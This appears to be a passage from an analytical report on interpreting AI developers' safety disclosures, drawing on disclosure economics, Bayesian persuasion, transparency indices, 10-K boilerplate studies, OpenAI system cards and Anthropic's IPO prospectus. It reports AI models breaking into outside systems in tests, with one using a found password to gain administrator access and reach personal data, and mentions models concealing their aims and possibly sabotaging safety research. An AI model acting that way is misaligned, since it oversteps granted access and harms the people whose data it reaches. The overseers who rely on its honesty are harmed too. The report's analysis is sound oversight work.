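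Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the general equation, which is easy to solve for a simple case. Let results be evenly spread from 0 to 1, and let half of all developers have one. Developers publish results above some cutoff T and withhold those below it. The silent group then contains the half of developers with no result, whose average safety is ½, and a further T/2 who are hiding one, whose average is T/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T has to equal the average of the silent group:

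T = (½ × ½ + T/2 × T/2) ÷ (½ + T/2)

This simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, which gives T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Out of 1,000 developers, 500 have no result, 293 publish theirs and 207 hide theirs. Readers rate every silent developer at 0.41, which is about twice the hiders' true average of 0.21 and less than the untested developers deserve.

The outcome depends heavily on how many developers have a result.

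| Share of developers with a result | Results below this are withheld | Share of silent developers who are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Outsiders can learn more from a missing result if they know which tests the developer has run. If a developer has published biology scores for its last five models, it almost certainly has them for the sixth, so a missing score is a bad sign. A company that has never mentioned biology may not have tested for it, in which case its silence is evidence of neither a bad result nor safety. A safety framework that commits the company to a named test on every major model makes later silence more informative. Phrases like "as appropriate" make it less informative, because the developer may plausibly not have run the test.

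The model is probably too harsh, and a reader who treated every gap as the worst possible news would often be wrong. Smith notes that real managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps to earn a reputation for candor or to avoid lawsuits. AI developers also disclose bad news, as when Anthropic reported that its AI models had committed cyberattacks during internal tests.

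### Whether people are suspicious enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which one player, the sender, had private information and could disclose or withhold it. A second player, the receiver, then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, which they predicted accurately on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

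Moderate trust is enough to stop the unraveling. Suppose readers take silence to mean 30 on the scale from 0 to 100. Every developer below 30 then stays silent. Their true average is 15, so readers overrate them by 15 points on average, and none of them has a reason to disclose. In the laboratory, feedback could correct this kind of mistake, but outsiders seldom find out what a developer's withheld result was, so they have little chance to learn.

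Forcing developers to publish would not fully solve the problem. In a second experiment, reported in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2022), senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complex to make the report. They chose complex reports over half the time and benefited from doing so, because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. *Complex Disclosure* suggests that receivers may have been naive about why a report was complex, or overconfident about their ability to understand it.

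Much of a 210-page system card is detail that outsiders ask for, so it would be unfair to conclude that it is meant to confuse people. Specialists also read these documents closely and tell others what they find, which the players in the experiment could not do. The risk is greater for readers who stop at the summary and miss findings such as the one about Mythos 5 and safety research.

### Choosing a test that most models pass

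A developer can influence readers without hiding or misreporting anything, because it chooses the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate but must report the full outcome. The judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions 30% of the time, but the prosecutor can design one that leads to convictions 60% of the time.

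The same arithmetic applies to a developer whose reader thinks 30% of models are safe and accepts any model that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The developer designs a test that every safe model and 3/7 of unsafe models pass. Of 1,000 models, 300 are safe and all of them pass. Of the 700 unsafe ones, 300 pass. Half of the 600 models that pass are therefore safe, so the reader accepts them all.

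The reader gains nothing from the test, despite knowing exactly how it works and reasoning correctly. By rejecting every model without a test, the reader would have been right about the 700 unsafe ones. With the test, the reader is right about 300 accepted models and 400 rejected ones, which is also 700. In this design, a failure proves that a model is unsafe, but a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 7/3 in favor of safety.

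A reader who required more confidence would get a better test. If the reader's starting probability that a model is safe is below the confidence it requires, the share of models that pass can be at most the starting probability divided by the required confidence. If the reader required 90% confidence, at most a third of models could pass, and the developer would have to design a test that only about 33 of the 700 unsafe models pass. But if customers would buy the model anyway, a developer that cares only about their decision gains nothing by running an informative test. This is probably true of many AI customers when the test is for weapons risks.

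Outsiders often have less information than the judge, because they don't see the full design. A choice of test can also mislead people unintentionally. In 2025, OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology questions in a format where the model picks one correct answer. o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would have seen no increase in danger. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI can't have ignored it. The scores OpenAI reported were accurate but hid an improvement, probably because the easier format was close to saturation.

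### What three detailed reports left out

Reed and colleagues, two of them at the research organisation GovAI, compared the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Developers following STREAM state, for instance, how many questions a test had, how testers handled elicitation, how human experts performed, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The three reports were among the most detailed available. They came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies had not agreed to follow it.

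Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight were met fully. The reports met fewer criteria for any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model only with other Gemini models on six tests, so readers could see that it was improving but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of the virology test. Even so, most readers would see the results very differently with the expert scores included.

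An omission is more suspicious when competitors have published the same information. OpenAI and Anthropic both published human scores for the virology test, so it is hard to argue that Google had to leave them out. But Google published the margin of error for its virology score, and the other two did not. Since each company left out something that a competitor published, habit and haste probably explain much of what is missing.

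All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None included an example question, fully described elicitation, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning a difficult procedure.

For anyone judging an assurance, the most serious omission is a statement of what would have changed the conclusion. If no set of scores would have led the developer to report a higher risk, the scores are not evidence for its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted to know how the results would combine. They ask for a public indication, in advance, of what set of results would count as worrying, but not for a binding rule.

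The comparison is small and requires judgement. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, then all three authors settled disagreements. They also invited each company to object. They measured how well the companies reported their tests, so a badly designed test could score well. Their overall impression was that reports had become more detailed over time.

### Late and missing cards

In 2025 three developers released models without publishing a model card or system card the same day. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published the first model card for it about three weeks later, explaining that the early version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and dated its model card 20 August. It doesn't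 seem to have explained the delay.

Google's explanation is weak, because the public was already using the model and could misuse it whatever Google called it. The missing results included mildly bad news. Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed Google's early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, although Google judged that it had not reached the threshold itself, according to a table compiled in late 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Google did eventually publish this result, so the delay did not amount to suppression, but people who had to decide in March whether to use the model did so without it.

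OpenAI's explanation is better, at least for dangerous capabilities. Two days after GPT-4.1, it released o3, a stronger model, with a detailed card. If o3 was below a threshold, a weaker model was unlikely to be above it, and outsiders could compare the two models on public benchmarks. The argument doesn't cover behaviour, because a weaker model may deceive its users more often than a stronger one. Outsiders could therefore infer little from the o3 card about how honest GPT-4.1 was.

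A developer's silence should worry outsiders most when they know it has unpublished results, which makes Grok 4 the most troubling case. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said publicly in July that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. Its later model card contained results on biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and deception, but none on whether the model could automate AI research.

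The institute's table covers eight companies and shows that whole subjects were missing from many reports.

| Company and model | Biology or chemistry | Cybersecurity | Automating AI research | Scheming or deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Biology only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
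| xAI, Grok 4 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Mentioned without details | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek R1, Z.ai GLM-4.6, Alibaba Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Dye's ambiguity is greatest in the last row. The three Chinese companies may have run no such tests, or may have run them only for their government or themselves. Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed tests to assess whether Llama 4 could help people attack with such weapons, but it did not disclose its methods or results.

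By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both publishing safety documents when they released their strongest models. But a system card normally accompanies a release, so a cancelled model such as GPT-6.1 Astra usually doesn't get one, and outsiders know about its failed tests mainly from press reports. If developers document only the models they approve, outsiders see many favourable verdicts but can't count the unfavourable ones, and they need that count to judge how strict a developer is. Anthropic's risk reports are an improvement because they also cover some models that only its staff use.

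### What the transparency indices measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their models on society. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

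Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers replaced many questions and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also gathered the evidence themselves for six companies that did not submit a report, including Anthropic, and companies that prepared their own reports tended to score higher. But scores also fell for six companies that appeared in both years, by 2 points for Amazon, 5 for Anthropic, 6 for Google, 14 for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral.

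The clearest evidence of withdrawal is a figure that a company used to publish and no longer does. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but did not do so in 2025. A company that has published a figure before can't easily claim that it is unable to measure that figure or could never publish it. The figure may still have become more sensitive as competition increased.

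Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. They said more about tests of capability and risk, but often too little for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. This omission is fairly harmless for a rule-out test, because a model that has seen the answers will look more dangerous than it is. It matters more for a test of good behaviour, because a model may have learned the right responses to those particular questions and behave worse on others.

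Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. In the unraveling argument, each company publishes to separate itself from the one below. A company has no such reason to publish if customers don't reward it for being more open than average.

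The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a later and broader assessment in which seven experts graded nine companies. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. The other five received a D or D−. Reviewers still found no data from xAI on automating AI research, which was also missing from the Grok 4 card of August 2025. DeepSeek and Mistral were among the companies that had not published a full safety framework.

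These grades are a poor guide to how much test evidence a company withholds. The information-sharing grade also covers a company's policy positions and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company could publish every test result and still lose marks. A high transparency score means outsiders have more information for judging a model, but the model may still be unsafe.

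### Redactions and unmarked gaps

Developers often have good reasons to withhold information. A test question about making a pathogen could teach someone how to make it, and a description of a successful jailbreak could help people use it. Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. Elicitation methods can be commercially valuable.

Such costs stop the unraveling even when everyone knows that a result exists. Smith describes a model of this by Verrecchia. On the scale from 0 to 100, suppose that publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points. The developer then publishes only if its result is at least 10 points better than what readers assume when it stays silent. This puts the cutoff at 20. Results below 20 stay hidden, so readers take silence to mean 10, and a developer with exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether it publishes or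 not. If publishing costs 50 points or more, nobody publishes, and readers no longer have reason to treat silence as bad news.

How readers should treat a gap depends on how convincing the reason for it is, which they can judge only if the developer marks the gap and explains it. The risk of misuse is a good reason to remove a pathogen's name from a question, but a poor reason to remove the model's score. Trade secrecy may justify withholding the details of an elicitation method, but it hardly justifies withholding the number of attempts the model had.

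When a developer discloses that results are missing, readers can also work out how much those results could matter. Suppose a developer reports that a model answered 40% of 80 questions correctly and that it has withheld the results on another 20. The score on all 100 must be between 32% and 52%. If the warning level is 60%, the missing results can't change the conclusion, but if it is 50%, they could. If the developer had reported the 40% without mentioning the other 20 questions, readers would have had no reason to calculate a range. Google disclosed this kind of gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it tested on five of the seven RE-Bench tasks, leaving out two because of security concerns about internet access.

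A developer may lose by being open about a redaction. In the earlier example, where only half of developers had a result, readers treated an unexplained silence as 41 on this scale. A developer that admits it is withholding a result can no longer be mistaken for one that has none. If readers think it would have lost only 10 points by publishing, they will estimate its result at 10. A developer with a bad result would much rather leave the gap unmarked, and even one with an honest reason for secrecy may worry that readers won't believe that reason.

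Developers can reduce this problem by deciding what to redact before they know the results. If a company announces that it will always remove the names of pathogens and always publish the scores, outsiders can't infer anything about the model's performance from a missing name. Reed and colleagues recommend showing material that has to stay secret to an independent third party, who can publicly confirm that the developer followed good practice. STREAM gives a developer credit for an omitted detail if the developer says the detail is sensitive and a third party has vouched for it. Outsiders then have to trust the third party instead of guessing why the detail is missing.

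## What studies of boilerplate in company reports found

A gap in a system card can make readers suspicious, but they usually don't notice a sentence carried over from the last card, and they can't tell from reading it whether the developer reconsidered it or just left it in. Researchers in accounting and finance have studied the same problem in company reports. Most companies listed in the United States file an annual report called a 10-K, which since 2005 has had to include a section on risk factors, the things that could seriously hurt the business. Critics complain that much of this text is boilerplate, standard wording repeated across companies or years with few specifics. Researchers can test how far the critics are right because thousands of companies file these reports under the same headings, and share prices roughly show how investors responded.

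### How researchers measure boilerplate

The simplest measures count shared words. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, explain one called cosine similarity with a few short sentences. For each word in either text, one counts how often it occurs in the first text (a) and in the second (b). Then

cosine similarity = sum of a × b ÷ (√(sum of a²) × √(sum of b²))

"We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five words, so their cosine similarity is 5 ÷ (√5 × √6), or 0.91. "We expect weakness in sales" shares only two words with the first sentence, so their similarity is 0.40. A related measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words two texts share by the number that appear in either. It is 0.83 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second.

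Neither measure accounts for meaning, which matters for assurances because a developer can repeat the same kind of claim in different words. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote of a model, "It does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement." In July it wrote of three models, "None of them reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement."

| Sentences compared | Cosine | Jaccard | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
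| The February and July sentences on self-improvement | 0.42 | 0.27 | Almost the same |
| "It does not reach High capability on cybersecurity", with and without "not" | 0.94 | 0.88 | Opposite |

Software can find the passages that changed, but a person still has to read them.

Other measures compare a company with its peers. *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting* (Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2015) measured how much of each report consists of sentences containing a four-word phrase that many companies use. A phrase that nearly every company uses is unlikely to reveal much about any one of them. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) also tracked "stickiness", the text a company carries over from its previous report, and "redundancy", the text it repeats within the same report.

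Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how specific the text is. They used software to count names of people, places and organisations, as well as dates, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the length of the section. OpenAI's February sentence on self-improvement would score zero. To support their measure, Hope and colleagues cite a 2015 lawsuit in which investors sued Wayfair, an online furniture seller, for discussing the risk of competition without naming its competitor Overstock.

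These measures are crude. Loughran and McDonald warn in their survey *Textual Analysis in Accounting and Finance* (2016) that methods of this kind are "substantially less precise" than the quantitative methods usual in the field. Cohen and colleagues used four measures of similarity, two of which had a correlation of only 0.19 with each other. Errors of this size partly cancel out over thousands of reports, but they make a score for any single document unreliable.

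### Whether risk factors tell investors anything

Risk factors do contain information, so the critics are wrong if they mean that the section is empty. Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures*, studied the section after it became compulsory, using its word count as their main measure. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it, and they gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. The researchers then isolated the part of each disclosure that investors could not have expected. When that part was larger, investors afterwards treated the company as riskier. After allowing for this change in perceived risk, the gap between the prices at which people would buy and sell the company's shares also became smaller. This gap tends to widen when some traders know more than others, so the disclosures seem to have given the less informed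 traders new information.

Kravet and Muslu (2013), in *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions*, counted sentences containing words related to risk. When a company added such sentences, its share price became more volatile, trading increased, and analysts' revised forecasts differed more. These effects were weaker when the additions were specific to one company than when its whole industry was making them. One would expect the opposite if companies were revealing their own risks. Investors may instead have been responding to industry news available elsewhere, and Kravet and Muslu took the result as some support for the complaint that risk disclosures are boilerplate.

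The two studies' findings can both be true, because a new warning can narrow the gap between informed and uninformed traders while giving analysts more to disagree about. Both studies show only that the section as a whole gives investors some information on average, not that a typical sentence gives them much.

Readers seem to learn more from specific text. Hope and colleagues found that the market reacted more strongly to filings with more specific risk factors, and that analysts were better at assessing the risk of the companies that wrote them. They measured the size of the price movement, not its direction, which is reasonable for testing whether a text informed people rather than pleased them. Companies with more happening may still both name more things in their filings and have larger price movements, although the researchers tried to control for such differences.

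Recent experiments are a reason to be cautious about specific detail. In *Fruitless effort?* (2025), non-professional investors saw either nothing about how a company managed a risk, a generic description, or a specific one. Those who read the specific description judged the company more favourably than those who read nothing. Such descriptions are closer to an AI developer's assurances than ordinary risk factors are. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports that specific text about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, because the risk felt more knowable. A developer could therefore gain trust by adding names and figures to a card, such as OpenAI's figure of 700,000 hours spent searching for jailbreaks, even if they had little to do with how dangerous the model was.

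### Why the boilerplate keeps growing

Dyer and colleagues found that 10-K reports became longer, more redundant and harder to read between 1996 and 2013, with more boilerplate and more text carried over from the year before. The reports also became less specific, and the share of hard information fell.

Dyer and colleagues divided the text of the reports into 150 topics, using a technique that groups words that tend to occur together. Three topics accounted for virtually all the growth in length: fair value (the estimated market value of a company's assets), internal financial controls, and risk factors. New requirements from regulators and accounting standard-setters explained most of the growth, so it is not good evidence that companies were trying to bury bad news. In a published response, *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, Miller (2017) advised readers not to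 draw strong conclusions from any one finding, because the study takes such a high-level view.

Rules can also reduce boilerplate. Lang and Stice-Lawrence studied annual reports from more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States, and found less boilerplate after countries adopted international accounting standards. This improvement was associated with better results for the companies, such as shares that were easier to trade. Requiring companies to discuss a subject seems to produce stock phrases fairly reliably, but much depends on what the rule asks for and who enforces it.

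Something similar could happen to system cards now that legislators draw on developers' safety frameworks. If a law requires a statement about each named danger, every card will contain one, and the easiest way to write it is to copy the previous card's statement and change the model name. Readers could then infer from the statement's presence only that the developer had complied.

Warnings also accumulate because companies have little reason to delete them. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Nelson and Pritchard, who found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits revised their cautionary language more from year to year. When that risk fell, they kept the old warnings. An old warning may therefore describe a danger that passed years ago.

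### When the wording changes

If a company usually reuses last year's text, a change means that somebody had a reason to make it. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, tested this idea on the section where managers discuss the year's results. Companies whose business had changed more rewrote more of the section. Share prices also moved more when the revisions were heavy, though analysts did not revise their earnings forecasts accordingly. Over a decade, however, these sections grew longer but changed less from year to year, and share prices reacted less to the changes. Brown and Tucker suggested that the section was becoming less useful.

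Cohen and colleagues disagreed. Their evidence suggests that changes in company reports still contained information, but investors missed it until the news came out some other way. They compared every annual and quarterly report filed by American companies from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's report for the same period a year earlier, and sorted the companies into five groups by how similar the two reports were. Brown and Tucker had found a price reaction that weakened over time, but Cohen and colleagues found almost none in the days around the filing. Over the following months, however, buying shares in the companies whose reports had changed least and betting against those whose reports had changed most earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percentage points a month more than standard models of risk could explain, or up to 7% a year. The gain kept growing for up to 18 months and did not reverse.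 Changes in the reports also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies.

Cohen and colleagues found the largest difference, 1.88 percentage points a month (over 22% a year), when they sorted companies by changes in the risk factors section alone. The t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, is 2.76, implying a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.2 points. They also estimated the effect for other kinds of change, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, and traders may since have reduced the effect by acting on it.

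Cohen and colleagues' main example is Baxter International, a maker of medical products. In its report for 2008, Baxter wrote that additional charges related to its Colleague infusion pump were possible. In the report for 2009, it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". It also mentioned the pump nearly three times as often and referred more often to recalls and to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. Baxter filed that report on 23 February 2010, and its share price hardly moved. The New York Times reported in late April that the regulator was tightening its rules on such pumps, and in early May that Baxter was recalling its own. The price fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles. An attentive reader of the report had two months' warning. However, Cohen and colleagues chose a dramatic case,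 and many rewritten sentences are not followed by such news.

When the researchers classified the changes by tone, 86% were negative. The other 14% predicted better returns, so readers need to know what changed, not just that something did. One likely reason for the imbalance is that shareholders mostly sue companies for leaving out bad news.

Investors routinely see a company's financial figures beside those of earlier years, but hardly anyone compares the prose in its report with last year's. According to a figure Cohen and colleagues quote, investors download the average company's report from the regulator's website only about 28 times just after it appears. When more of the people downloading a report also downloaded the previous one, presumably to compare them, the immediate price movements were larger and the later ones smaller. Investors also coped better when the company pointed out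 the comparison itself, with a phrase such as "compared to last year".

Repeated text was also informative. Companies that changed little did better than expected, so "same as last year" was mildly good news. Such news is better when the company would readily have changed the sentence if things had got worse. Suppose the risk from a developer's models rises substantially at one release in ten. A conscientious developer rewrites its assurance in 60% of those cases, and in 5% of the others for unrelated reasons. Out of 1,000 releases, the risk has risen in 60 of the 105 with a rewritten assurance (57%) and in 40 of the 895 with a repeated one (4.5%). For a developer that rewrites only 10% of the time when the risk rises, the figures are 18% and 9.5%, so a repeated assurance barely changes the reader's initial estimate of 10%.

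### Three OpenAI cards side by side

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 cover eight months in which its models became much better at hacking. Their opening summaries are short enough to compare by hand.

| Subject | November 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | "does not reach High capability" | Treated as High because "we cannot rule out the possibility" | Treated as High; does not reach Critical |
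| Biology | Treated as High, with the safeguards used for GPT-5 | Same sentence, except that "GPT-5" becomes "other models in the GPT-5 family" | Treated as High, in a new sentence that also covers cybersecurity |
| AI self-improvement | "does not reach High capability" | Unchanged | Reworded, with the same verdict |
| Safeguards as a whole | No general verdict | No general verdict | Adapted to each model "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks" |

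Outsiders learned most from the February change on cybersecurity, since it came with new safeguards and an admission that the old verdict no longer held. But anyone who read only the summaries would have seen a model safely below the threshold and then one that might be over it, when most of the improvement had come while OpenAI was still using the old wording. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on a set of professional hacking puzzles. Its three-point lead on the test of web vulnerabilities amounts to about three attempts out of 102, since OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each. The new model did meet OpenAI's consistency requirement, which GPT-5.2-Codex had not.

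The body of the November card described that climb in more detail. Of four simulated network attacks that OpenAI gave to both models, GPT-5.1 could complete one and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete all four. But in tests by Irregular, the outside security company, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26 of 41 challenges, fewer than the 29 solved by the older GPT-5. That result may understate the model's ability, because Irregular did not have time to make full use of a feature for working through very long tasks, which OpenAI credited for much of the gain. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model was not High, but recommended harder tests and faster work on safeguards, which suggests that the company did not expect that verdict to last.

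In July the cybersecurity summary again used the phrase "do not reach", but this time about the higher threshold. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5.6 models "do not reach our risk framework's highest level (Critical)". Someone skimming the cards for reassurance will find it in both November and July, although the July wording allows for a far more dangerous model.

The change to the biology sentence in February probably means nothing, because OpenAI added only five words to a 27-word sentence and the safeguards seem to have been the same. The list of biology tests below it changed in a more interesting way, from five tests in the November card to four in the February card. OpenAI removed a set of long questions about making biological threats and gave no reason in that section. OpenAI may have dropped them because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had refused to answer every one, which made the test useless for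 measuring what the model knew. Still, readers could discover the omission only by comparing the two lists.

The verdict on self-improvement stayed the same while the evidence for it changed. OpenAI wrote in November that the model had improved modestly on all its tests of this ability, and by July the company had replaced most of those tests. OpenAI had forecast the change in cybersecurity but made no such forecast for self-improvement.

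Some repeated text is informative because it shows that a problem has not been fixed. In November OpenAI said that technical problems had prevented it from running six of the 40 challenges in the web test, and in February it gave nearly the same explanation for the same number. A reader might excuse the first omission but ask after the second how much OpenAI cared about the result.

Developers could spare readers much of this work by marking what is new. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 presents its update on alignment risk as a set of differences from what came before. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many system cards, now concentrates on what is new in each. This saves time but can hide gradual change. If five cards in a row each describe a small increase in risk as no significant change, a reader who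 checks only the differences may never ask how large the total increase has become.

### What Anthropic tells investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The section on risk factors, which a prospectus must include, takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Some of that difference is probably due to fashion, because Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400.

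Anthropic was writing about the same technology for two audiences within a few months.

| Subject | Prospectus, October 2026 | System card of September or launch page of November |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Its strongest models "could provide meaningful assistance" to people developing them | Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts a novel one requires |
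| Safeguards | They "are incomplete", and people have got around them before | No evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1; "strong" safeguards on Fable 5.2 |
| Misalignment | Models have become better at concealing their aims, and the ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low" |
| Incidents in tests | Four models broke into outside systems, with one case described in detail | "recent incident disclosures" have increased Anthropic's uncertainty |

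The statements in each pair are compatible, since a safeguard can be strong but incomplete, and something that could happen may still be unlikely. Anthropic listed for investors what might go wrong, and told users and researchers how likely it judged some of those problems to be. People who read only one document would still get very different impressions depending on which one they read, particularly of the safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the warning that the safeguards are incomplete. Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong safeguards allowed it to offer Fable to everyone.

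The cards are more useful than the prospectus on weapons, because in them Anthropic says who could do what with the model's help. The prospectus sentence on weapons would be true of almost any recent leading model. The prospectus is more useful on the ability to check for misalignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports its warning about declining measurement and its warning that misaligned models could undermine Anthropic's own safety research because they increasingly carry it out. Both warnings are relevant to how far anyone should trust the word "low". Anthropic had repeated "very low" in its June and July cards, so replacing it in September at least gave readers a change to notice.

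People who read the prospectus disagreed about how candid it was. Mills called it "unusually candid" and wrote that no company in modern history had gone to such extremes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing the danger down, noting that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Anthropic writes that concerns "have been raised" that advanced AI could threaten humanity, but does not say how far it shares them. Both are right, because the prospectus is extreme compared with other companies' filings but muted compared with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said elsewhere. According to Nolan, Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

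Investors can sue over a danger that a prospectus left out, and cautionary language gives the company some legal protection. A careless company would therefore have almost as much reason as a careful one to write that its safeguards might fail. The account of the break-ins is better evidence because no other company could have copied it into its own filing. Anthropic disclosed that in one break-in a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. In the same passage, Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. This assurance carries somewhat more weight than the same sentence would in a system card, because investors could sue if it were false.

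### How far the comparison goes

Like annual reports, system cards are produced repeatedly by a small group of people under time pressure, with the last version at hand, so the temptation to reuse text is the same. It is reasonable to expect that readers will usually learn more from changes in a card than from repeated sentences, though no study has shown this for AI.

Companies add warnings to their filings and seldom remove them. AI developers tend instead to keep assurances, because customers may notice when one disappears. A developer may keep the sentence for as long as it can defend it, perhaps by narrowing the meaning of a term. A dropped or weakened assurance should therefore worry a reader more than an extra warning in a prospectus. However, cards have no fixed headings, so a missing sentence may have moved to another page or been dropped when the layout changed.

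AI researchers also lack the share prices that let Cohen and colleagues test whether rewritten risk factors meant trouble. Cohen and colleagues had twenty years of filings to study, whereas OpenAI publishes a handful of major cards a year, and outsiders seldom find out afterwards whether a verdict was right. They could use later test results and reported incidents instead of prices, but these are few, and many come from the developers themselves.

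Anthropic's shares will also have a price once they trade, but it will measure losses to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus contains little about risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. Losses to shareholders and losses to the public differ most in the worst outcomes. If a company is worth $500 billion, a disaster that did $1 trillion of damage and one that did $10 trillion could each wipe out its shareholders' investment, but they could lose no more than that. Anthropic warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Its share price could move sharply in response to a faulty product and still barely reflect the dangers described in its weapons thresholds.

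## What outside review adds

Shareholders and readers of a system card have to take the developer's internal evidence on trust. An outside reviewer can sometimes see part of that evidence and tell everyone else whether it supports the published verdict. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer saw and whether the developer could have blocked publication of an unwelcome review.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk documents under several different arrangements. METR's *Updates* page lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

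| Review | Subject | What METR saw | METR's view of the verdict | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to questions, one staff interview | Agreed | Checked the text under a nondisclosure agreement; changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | Agreed, with two major objections to the evidence | Veto and redaction; METR reworded one point |
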